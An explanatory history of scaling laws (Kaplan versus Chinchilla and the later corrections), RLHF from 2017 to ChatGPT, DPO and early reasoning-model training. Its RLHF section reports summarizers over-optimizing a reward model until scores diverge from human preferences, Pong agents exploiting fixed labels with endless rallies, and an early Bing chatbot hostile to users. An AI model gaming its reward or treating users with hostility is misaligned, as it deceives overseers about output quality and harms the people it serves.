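loss = *a* × *x*⁻ᵇ

Here *x* can be the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the compute. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(loss) = log *a* − *b* × log *x*

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −*b*. A power law therefore appears as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. On ordinary axes the same curve falls steeply and then flattens, and it is hard to see where it will go next. On logarithmic axes, a researcher can measure a few small models, draw the line and extend it to a model nobody has trained yet.

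Kaplan and colleagues found *b* = 0.076 for the number of parameters. Each doubling of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶, or about 0.95, whether the model grows from one million to two million or from one billion to two billion. Their exponent for compute was 0.050, so halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

### The lineage

Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Laboratories, where LeCun's group had built its digit readers, wanted to avoid training poor classifiers on a whole dataset. In *Learning Curves* (1993), they trained networks on growing portions of a collection of handwritten digits, fitted the error with a power law that levels off at a constant, and used the curve to predict the error after training on the full collection. The method covered only the effect of dataset size, and the dataset was small.

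Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft went much further in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). They trained programs on up to a billion words of text to choose between easily confused words, such as "principal" and "principle", and accuracy was still rising at the largest size. But the programs were simple classifiers, and the task was narrow.

Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu extended this research to deep networks in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (December 2017). They found that error fell as a power law of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Better network designs reduced the error but hardly changed the exponent. They also measured the network size needed for each amount of data, and found that data had to grow faster than the network. They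 did not combine data and network size in a single formula for error.

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (September 2019), by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, showed how to predict the error of a large network on a large dataset from runs with smaller networks and datasets. Their formula had no term for compute, so it did not directly tell a laboratory with a fixed number of chips how large a network to train or how much data to use.

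Kaplan and colleagues added compute as a variable. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of WebText2, an extended version of GPT-2's training text. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. The researchers noted in a footnote that Rosenfeld's paper appeared after they had finished their work. It was therefore not a prerequisite, and OpenAI probably had its results some months before January 2020.

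### Splitting a compute budget

To split a budget, researchers need to know what a training run costs. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Calculating how each parameter affected the error takes about four more. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the compute is therefore

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

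For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, very close to OpenAI's figure. The rule leaves out the compute attention uses to compare pairs of words, which is a small part of the total unless the text is very long.

If compute *C* is fixed, doubling the model's size means halving the training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the model size with the lowest loss at each level of compute grew in proportion to *C*⁰·⁷³, while the amount of text grew only in proportion to *C*⁰·²⁷. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

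*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict Kaplan's other exponents. Those exponents describe models trained until they stop improving. For such models, doubling the text lowers the loss by about 6% and doubling the model size lowers it by only 5%, so adding text seems to help more. For shorter runs, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula with one term that shrinks as the model grows, with an exponent of about 0.076, and another that shrinks as the number of training steps grows, with an exponent of 0.76. According to this formula, a model soon gets most of the benefit of longer training, and after that only a larger model helps much. They concluded that the most efficient run stops while its loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

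Hoffmann and colleagues asked the same question with larger models, most of them above 500 million parameters. They trained more than 400 and estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time, and picked the best size at each level of compute. The best size grew as *C*⁰·⁵⁰.
2. They fixed nine levels of compute, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size at each. The losses formed a valley, because small models lacked capacity and large ones saw too little text. The bottom of the valley moved as *C*⁰·⁴⁹.
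3. They fitted a formula to all the final losses, *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ. *E* is the unpredictability of the text itself, the second term is the loss due to limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited text. Minimising *L* for a fixed *C* gives an exponent of β/(α + β), which came to 0.46.

In the third method, the exponent is exactly one half when α and β are equal. Model size and training text should then grow in equal proportion, because the loss due to limited model size and the loss due to limited text fall at the same rate.

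The rules differ more as compute grows. This table shows how many times larger the model and its training text should become.

| Increase in compute | Kaplan: parameters | Kaplan: tokens | Hoffmann: parameters | Hoffmann: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 29 | 3.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 155 | 6.5 | 32 | 32 |

### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind already had a 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model about a quarter of that size, trained on more than four times as much text, would make better use of the same compute. They trained one and named it Chinchilla.

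| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute by the 6 × *N* × *D* rule (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |
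| Natural Questions, five solved examples | 24.5% | 31.5% |

The compute figures differ by 17% because the simple rule leaves out some of the arithmetic. Fuller counts for Gopher give 5.8 to 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the two runs used about the same amount of compute. On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. Its overall score exceeded the 63.4% that skilled forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. It also took much less compute to run, because it had a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

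Two other differences may have helped Chinchilla. It was trained with AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the weights that improved results in separate tests, and its larger training set may have included more of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only these two runs to compare at full scale. But the differences on exams and reading are large, and the smaller runs support the same conclusion. At 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat the 4.7-billion-parameter model that was optimal under Kaplan's rule.

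The new rule made the amount of training text much more important. By Hoffmann and colleagues' first method, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as OpenAI used. Even Chinchilla's training made 3.4 passes over its Wikipedia text.

### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the problem came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the parameters. It is usually raised from near zero during a warm-up and lowered again towards the end of the run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. If they judged a shorter run by the loss partway through this schedule, they underestimated it, because the learning rate was still high and the loss was worse than a run with a schedule matched to its length would have achieved.

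Two groups tested the explanation in June 2024 and found that it accounted for little of the gap. The main cause was that Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table and the output layer out of their counts of parameters and compute, because the trends looked cleaner without them. The embedding table turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and the output layer turns vectors back into probabilities for tokens. Omitting them hardly matters for a large model but removes almost all of a small one, because the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens regardless of the network's size.

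The models trained by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* show how large the effect is. The smallest had 5.2 million parameters with the output layer and 0.33 million without it, and the largest had 902 million and 826 million. From smallest to largest, the full count grows 174 times, but Kaplan's count, which leaves out the output layer, grows about 2,500 times. If the training text also grew 174 times, the true exponent would be 0.50, but Kaplan's count would give 0.60.

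Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, calculated the full effect. They took Hoffmann's fitted formula, excluded embeddings from the parameter count and simulated 20 models covering Kaplan's range of sizes. The best model size then appeared to grow as compute raised to a power of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. To check the calculation, they trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74.

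Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's setup and corrected it one step at a time, starting from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88. Kaplan's team had adjusted that figure to 0.73 by calculation because they noticed that their batches of text were too large for small models. Each row of the table keeps the earlier changes, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate after the warm-up.

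| Change | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and one other setting for each model size | 0.50 |

The warm-up mattered because it lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was often at least as long as the best run for a small model. Such a model then either spent its whole training with a learning rate that was too low or needed extra text to get past the warm-up. This made small models seem to need a lot of text, and the amount seemed to grow slowly with model size. Fitting the learning-rate decay to each run, the fix implied by Hoffmann's explanation, only lowered the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57.

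All of these errors shrink as models grow, because larger models have proportionally smaller embeddings, train well past the warm-up and are less sensitive to their settings. So Hoffmann and colleagues got the right exponent by training bigger models and counting every parameter, even though they mostly misidentified what had gone wrong.

### The flaw in Hoffmann's third method

Hoffmann's paper also had an error, which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI described in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered data on 240 of the training runs from a published graph, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They then repeated Hoffmann's third method and got a different formula.

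The published version implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, which their other two methods supported. It also gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated would take some 600,000 training runs. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed that the fit was off because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper made the fit even worse.

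The corrected formula is

*L* = 1.817 + 482/*N*⁰·³⁴⁸ + 2,085/*D*⁰·³⁶⁶

and it gives an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the first two methods. It also shows where Gopher fell short. The loss due to limited size comes to 0.050 for Gopher and 0.081 for Chinchilla, while the loss due to limited text comes to 0.132 and 0.075. Chinchilla gave up a little on size and gained nearly twice as much on text, for a total of 1.97 against Gopher's 2.00.

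### Why the correction took 26 months

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests two probable reasons the mistake wasn't found sooner. It made little difference until training runs became very large, and researchers found it fairly soon after that. Finding it also required many massive, expensive training runs. Byrnes wrote the post quickly and says he is no expert, so these are guesses, but each can be checked against numbers.

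The first is partly right. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that the two rules are about equally efficient at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but that the gap widens above them, reaching about 3.7 times at 2023 levels of compute. GPT-3 was already well above those scales, so OpenAI could have benefited from a better rule in early 2020. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model with the recommended balance of parameters and data could have reached GPT-3's loss with about 60% of the compute.

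The second reason describes how Hoffmann and colleagues found the answer, but it could have been found with less compute. One run at their highest fixed level of compute took 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1% of GPT-3's training compute. Porian and colleagues used about the same amount for their entire project of more than 900 runs, and a single repaired experiment took a twentieth of that. Judging from the model sizes and token counts, Pearce and Song's comparison of the two ways of counting took on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP, about as much as training one attention-based translator in 2014.

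These replications had the benefit of hindsight, as Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 network did. Pearce and Song started from Hoffmann's formula, and Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team had recommended. A researcher in 2020 would first have needed a reason to doubt Kaplan's rule.

There were reasons to doubt Kaplan's result. Porian and colleagues point out that in one of Kaplan's graphs, the best number of training steps for many compute budgets was no greater than the number of warm-up steps. Hestness's team had also found that data should grow faster than models, though they were studying how large a network a dataset needs rather than how to split compute.

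The clearest warning was in Kaplan's paper. The team noticed that two of their laws would eventually contradict each other, because the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed for the small amount of text used in training. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and wrote that their laws must break down at or before that point. Gopher's training run used about two-thirds of that compute.

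Few people seem to have followed this up, and some of the delay seems to have been habit. Hoffmann and colleagues listed five large models trained before Chinchilla. Four of them, including GPT-3, were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens, although their sizes ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters. Developers were also not strictly applying Kaplan's formula, which for Gopher's compute gives a model of roughly 480 to 800 billion parameters, depending on how one treats the batch size. They appear to have kept GPT-3's amount of text and made the model as large as their compute allowed.

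The error in Hoffmann's third method is a useful comparison because finding it required no training runs. Anyone with the paper could have noticed that the method's 70 tokens per parameter did not match the 20 from the other two methods, yet 25 months passed before Besiroglu and colleagues published. The cost of training cannot explain that delay, but low stakes might, since the other two methods already gave the right answer.

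Cost helps explain how the correction won acceptance. A handful of models with fewer than five million parameters could reveal the error cheaply, but they would probably not have persuaded a company to redesign a training run costing millions of dollars, especially when Kaplan's evidence extended to 1.5 billion parameters. Chinchilla's result was much harder to dismiss because its training run was as large as Gopher's, and it beat Gopher, a model four times its size, on public tests.

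### What has changed since

Later work has kept the equal split but narrowed its use. Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company also pays each time someone uses the model. Porian and colleagues say it is increasingly common to train medium-sized models on more text than the rule calls for, because smaller models cost less to run. The best ratio also depends on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which better data favoured somewhat larger models with fewer tokens per parameter.

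Researchers are still revising the formula. Hoffmann's version adds the loss due to limited model size to the loss due to limited training text. Kaplan's version adds a term for each limit and then raises the sum to a power, so the benefit of increasing one depends on the other. *Skaling* (2026) uses Kaplan's way of combining the terms with Hoffmann's exponents. Fitted to one large collection of training runs, the new formula had about half the error of Hoffmann's within the tested range (0.41 against 0.77). For the most distant predictions, which a laboratory needs when it plans its largest run, its error was only slightly lower (2.32 against 2.46).

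### The two counts

The chain runs from Kaplan's rule in January 2020 to Hoffmann's in March 2022.

In the historical count, the last prerequisites were Gopher and MassiveText, the text dataset DeepMind used for both Gopher and Chinchilla. DeepMind described them in December 2021, 23 months after Kaplan's paper. Because Gopher is a trained model and MassiveText is a dataset, those 23 months count as waiting, and the prerequisites count as ready only for the last three months before the Chinchilla paper. This overstates the wait, because DeepMind's researchers had both before describing them publicly.

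The strict count leaves out Gopher and MassiveText. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on Google's C4 web text, available since October 2019, and again got an exponent of 0.50. Porian and colleagues' experiments were small enough to run on 2020 GPUs. Everything the correction needed was therefore available when Kaplan's paper came out, 26 months before the correction.

If researchers had worked ten times faster, the correction would have come in April 2020 by the strict count, about 23 months early and a month before the GPT-3 paper. By the historical count, it would have come in December 2021, less than three months early. The 23-month gain depends on someone having worked on the problem throughout, and there is little sign that anyone did. Having a few more people check Kaplan's experiments in 2020 might have saved more time than speeding up the people who eventually checked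 them.

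## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, from early experiments to ChatGPT

A model that predicts text well does not necessarily do what its user asks. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on people's judgements, wrote the story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes both outputs and reports that the further training took less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining.

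Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) dates from June 2017, the same month as the transformer. ChatGPT, which made it famous, came out 65 months later, on 30 November 2022. The method may have been ready in 2017, when language models worth training with it did not yet exist, but this explanation fits the first 20 months of the gap much better than the remaining 45.

### Reinforcement learning

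The networks in the earlier chains learned from correct answers, such as the label on a photograph or the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent instead learns by taking actions and receiving a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which is a neural network in deep reinforcement learning. Over many attempts, training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others. For a language model, each action is the choice of a token, and the reward usually comes once the answer is complete.

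An update that is too large can ruin a policy, because the damaged policy then produces the next attempts. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in July 2017, limits how much one batch of attempts can change the policy.

Reinforcement learning can take millions of attempts, each of which needs a reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but no simple program can score how helpful an answer is, and paying people to judge every attempt would cost too much. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a small sample of attempts, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict how they would judge the rest.

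### From comparisons to a reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people which of two attempts was better, because people compared attempts more consistently than they scored them. To turn comparisons into scores, they used a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*ₐ) / [exp(*r*ₐ) + exp(*r*ᵦ)]

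Here *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the reward model's scores for the two attempts. Only the difference between them matters, as in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2 and summary B a score of 1. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 7.39/10.11, or 73%. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient almost three times as large. After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score summaries that nobody has read.

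### The penalty for drifting

A reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those people compared. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of models against the same reward model, optimizing each more strongly than the last. People liked the summaries better at first, but with further optimization the summaries got worse even though the predicted reward was higher. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

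To prevent this, RLHF subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point:

total reward = *r* − β × ln(π/ρ)

In this formula, π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, ρ is the probability that the starting model would give it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) also includes the formula for the best possible policy under this penalty, in which π is proportional to ρ × exp(*r*/β).

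Suppose A and B are the only possible summaries, and the starting model writes A 20% of the time and B 80%. With the scores of 2 and 1 from before, the best policy writes A 40% of the time if β is 1, 65% if β is 0.5 and 99.98% if β is 0.1. Real prompts have too many possible answers for this calculation, so PPO approaches the best policy by trial and error.

### Robots and games, 2009 to 2017

Researchers had trained agents on human feedback before anyone combined it with deep networks. In 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented TAMER, which learned a reward function from a human trainer's feedback. The tasks were simple enough for the agent to learn quickly. In 2011, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag began training agents on preferences between whole attempts at a task. Their experiments involved at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and relied on hand-chosen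 features of behaviour. Aaron Wilson and colleagues introduced comparisons of short segments in 2012, but a program made the comparisons in place of a human.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's 2012 system. They replaced the hand-chosen features with neural networks, which let them train simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and agents that played Atari games from screen images. They also gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them.

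With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The team also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, although there was no obvious formula for rewarding a good backflip. For one Atari game, the computing cost about $25 and the labels about $36 at the US minimum wage.

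This step required deep reinforcement learning, which was first used to play Atari games in 2013. The two training algorithms the team used date from 2015 and 2016. The team did not use PPO because it came out a month after this work.

### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Three OpenAI projects then applied the method to language.

| Work | Task | Starting model | Human labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
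| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | Continue a story in a given style; summarise | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 5,000 comparisons for each style, 60,000 for each type of summary | People preferred the styled text to GPT-2's 86% of the time or more; the summaries were mostly copied sentences |
| Stiennon and colleagues, September 2020 | Summarise Reddit posts | GPT-3 type, 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 64,832 comparisons | People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time |
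| Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | Follow instructions of any kind | GPT-3, 1.3 to 175 billion | Training sets of 13,000 prompts with model answers and 33,000 with rankings | People preferred the largest model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time |

The first project's summarization model copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time. Labelers still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones in 96% of cases. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were looking for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. When choosing the best of four summaries, labelers agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. The system also trained on labels as they came in, so it had sometimes already used a poor labeler's answers by the time anyone noticed.

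Stiennon and colleagues instead collected labels in large batches, wrote detailed instructions and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. Training also started from a model that had learned from human-written summaries. The resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries were preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only from human-written summaries. Collecting the labels took thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for a larger version of the model took about 320 GPU-days.

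Training a model to follow instructions requires examples of what people ask for. Customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI had contractors write the first ones. In January 2021 it gave customers an early InstructGPT trained only on example answers written by contractors, and the prompts customers typed into it became most of the data for the next version. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each prompt. Four outputs yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so 33,000 prompts gave at least about 200,000 comparisons.

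Existing academic datasets were a poor substitute for customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained separate versions of GPT-3 on two large collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared them with a baseline version trained only on the contractors' example answers. People preferred the FLAN and T0 versions to the baseline less than 30% of the time, but preferred InstructGPT to it 73% of the time. Academic tasks consist largely of classification and questions with short answers, which made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

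### Whether the method was waiting for language models

Christiano recalls wanting to move to language immediately. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, later the lead author of the GPT-2 paper, helped him build an LSTM prototype, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Amodei, who supervised Christiano at OpenAI, describes himself as a co-inventor of RLHF and as the leader of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and former colleagues have said that OpenAI scaled up language models partly to get models capable enough for RLHF.

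Larger models made the method work better. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for doubling the number of labels. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts, and a weaker model has fewer such abilities.

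A lack of models explains only part of the delay. Christiano had planned to finish the language version in the first half of 2018 and says his timelines were about two and a half times too optimistic. The team had to build much of its own software while colleagues were building GPT-2. Between 2019 and 2020, the summaries improved from copied sentences to text that people preferred to human writing, even though the smaller 2020 model had less than twice as many parameters as the 2019 one. Better labels and a better starting point probably account for much of the improvement.

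InstructGPT provides the strongest evidence. People preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the full GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. This small InstructGPT model had slightly fewer parameters than the largest GPT-2 of February 2019. If it was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, pretraining took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly twice the estimate for GPT-2. A company could have afforded such a model in 2019.

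People may prefer a model's answers even if it knows less or reasons less well than another model. The small InstructGPT was also slightly less truthful than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size on one standard test. A chatbot built on it would have been much less capable than ChatGPT, though perhaps already useful. The lack of good language models convincingly explains the delay up to early 2019. After that, much of the time went into collecting labels, writing software and deciding what to build.

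### The eight months before ChatGPT

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its customers in January 2022 and published the paper in March. According to its launch announcement, ChatGPT used the same methods with added training conversations, and its base model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022. The methods and the base model therefore existed about eight months before ChatGPT's release.

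Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that people at OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a "research preview", a more polished version of two-year-old technology, and expected little from it. OpenAI had already given it to a small test group, about a tenth of whom used it every day, according to The Verge (2024). Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. With two weeks of November left and much of the system already in place, Schulman decided to launch it.

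The idea of a general assistant also predated ChatGPT. In December 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed working towards one at Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff. Google had the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, which were meant more for fun than for practical tasks, according to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a summary of an interview with Schulman. Schulman's own work on chat grew out of WebGPT, a question-answering project.

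People disagree about how much reinforcement learning contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano's 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. It gives more weight to the chat format, easy access and the public's unfamiliarity with progress since GPT-3. Christiano was defending his research against the charge that it had sped up AI, so he had a reason to play down its commercial effect. A critic pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which was often hostile to users and had apparently been trained without RLHF. Others blamed poor training data for its behaviour.

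OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 allow a rough comparison. The first learned from outputs that people had rated highly, while the second, released days before ChatGPT, used PPO with a reward model. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them, and their training data may also have differed. The 73% preference for InstructGPT over the version trained only on example answers is a cleaner result and suggests that feedback substantially improved the answers. It is harder to tell whether the public would have noticed.

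TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes Schulman as saying that, with full hindsight, a few people could probably have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. A second TeamDay page summarizes his view as being that the obstacle was a lack of insight rather than resources. Suitable GPUs were available to rent from late 2017, so his claim is plausible as far as hardware goes. But "full hindsight" includes knowing that large-scale pretraining would work, which OpenAI took until 2020 to establish.

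### Direct preference optimization

In May 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University presented direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO shows that earlier work could have left out both.

The derivation starts from the best possible policy, in which π is proportional to ρ × exp(*r*/β). Solving for the reward gives

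*r* = β × ln(π/ρ) + *c*

where *c* depends on the prompt but not on the answer. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, *c* cancels out. Putting the rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula then gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*d*)], with *d* = β × [ln(πₐ/ρₐ) − ln(πᵦ/ρᵦ)]

The formula now contains only probabilities that the two language models can calculate. Backpropagation can adjust the model directly so that this formula fits people's choices.

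In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the probability of A rose from 20% to 65% and that of B fell from 80% to 35%. The difference *d* is therefore 0.5 × (1.18 + 0.83), or about 1, which is the original gap between the two scores. The predicted preference for A is again 73%.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue. At that scale, neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning loop was necessary. RLHF still needed a capable base model and human comparisons of outputs.

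DPO also appeared long after everything it needed was available. Ziegler and colleagues had published the formula for the best policy in September 2019, 44 months before DPO, and released some of their labels. Stiennon and colleagues released all of their comparisons a year later. The simpler method could have saved these teams a lot of engineering. Ziegler's group complained that running data collection, reward-model training and reinforcement learning together slowed development, and that a bug in any of the three broke the whole process.

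In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and earlier experiments suggest how this can fail. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, some agents in the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they kept up endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a model trained with continually updated labels to those from a model trained with fixed labels about 64% of the time, although updating made no difference for the style tasks. Both experiments used reward models, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO. But as a DPO model changes, old comparisons also cover less of what it now writes, unless researchers collect new ones and train it again.

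A reward model can also score any number of new outputs. Ziegler's summariser was trained on two million outputs using 60,000 human labels, whereas basic DPO trains only on the outputs people compared. When a program can check each answer, as in the training of reasoning models, reinforcement learning can use the result of that check directly.

### The two counts

The chain runs from June 2017 to November 2022. This table gives the historical count in months.

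| Step | Last prerequisite to arrive | Waiting time | Time after readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, June 2018 | Transformer, June 2017 | 0 | 12 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | GPT-2, February 2019 | 8 | 7 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, September 2020 | GPT-3 models, May 2020 | 8 | 4 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | Customers' prompts, from January 2021 | 4 | 14 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | InstructGPT, March 2022 | 0 | 8 |
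| Total | | 20 | 45 |

Some of the 14 months before the InstructGPT paper were also spent waiting for customers' prompts to accumulate. But OpenAI's staff had GPT-2 and the GPT-3 models before the public knew of them, so the table overstates the waits for those models.

The strict count leaves out PPO, the two summarisation projects and GPT-3.5. It also leaves out customers' prompts, on the assumption that contractors could have written enough varied ones. It keeps GPT-3, because a much smaller model would probably not have made a comparable chatbot. The ready date is then May 2020, with 35 months of waiting before it and 30 months after. The strict count has more waiting than the historical one because it treats the whole period before GPT-3, including the months of research on GPT-1 and Ziegler's project, as a wait for a trained model.

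If the people working on feedback had been ten times faster and everyone else had kept the same pace, a chatbot built on GPT-3 could have appeared around August 2020 by the strict count, 27 months before ChatGPT did. By the historical count, they would still have had to wait until early 2022 for GPT-3.5, so ChatGPT would have appeared that spring, seven or eight months early.

Most of the wait for GPT-3 was time other people spent on research. If those researchers had also worked ten times faster, GPT-3 could have appeared in early 2018 by the strict count, and a chatbot built on it could have followed that spring, close to the beginning of the period Schulman named. Even these dates are too early, because GPT-3's training run would still have taken months.

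## Reasoning models and what their training had to wait for

ChatGPT learned from people's judgements, which take time to collect. For a maths problem with a known answer, a program can check the model's answer without a human judge. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which its staff had called Strawberry (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*). It was the first well-known reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate steps before it answers.

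GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024 without reasoning training, solved 9.3% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, while the December 2024 version of o1 solved 79.2%. Both figures come from *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that matched o1 in January 2025. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper that September. But a simple form of the training method had already been published in March 2022.

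### The recipe

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several solutions. They differ because it picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Training makes the successful solutions more probable and the failed ones less probable.
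4. The process repeats with new problems.

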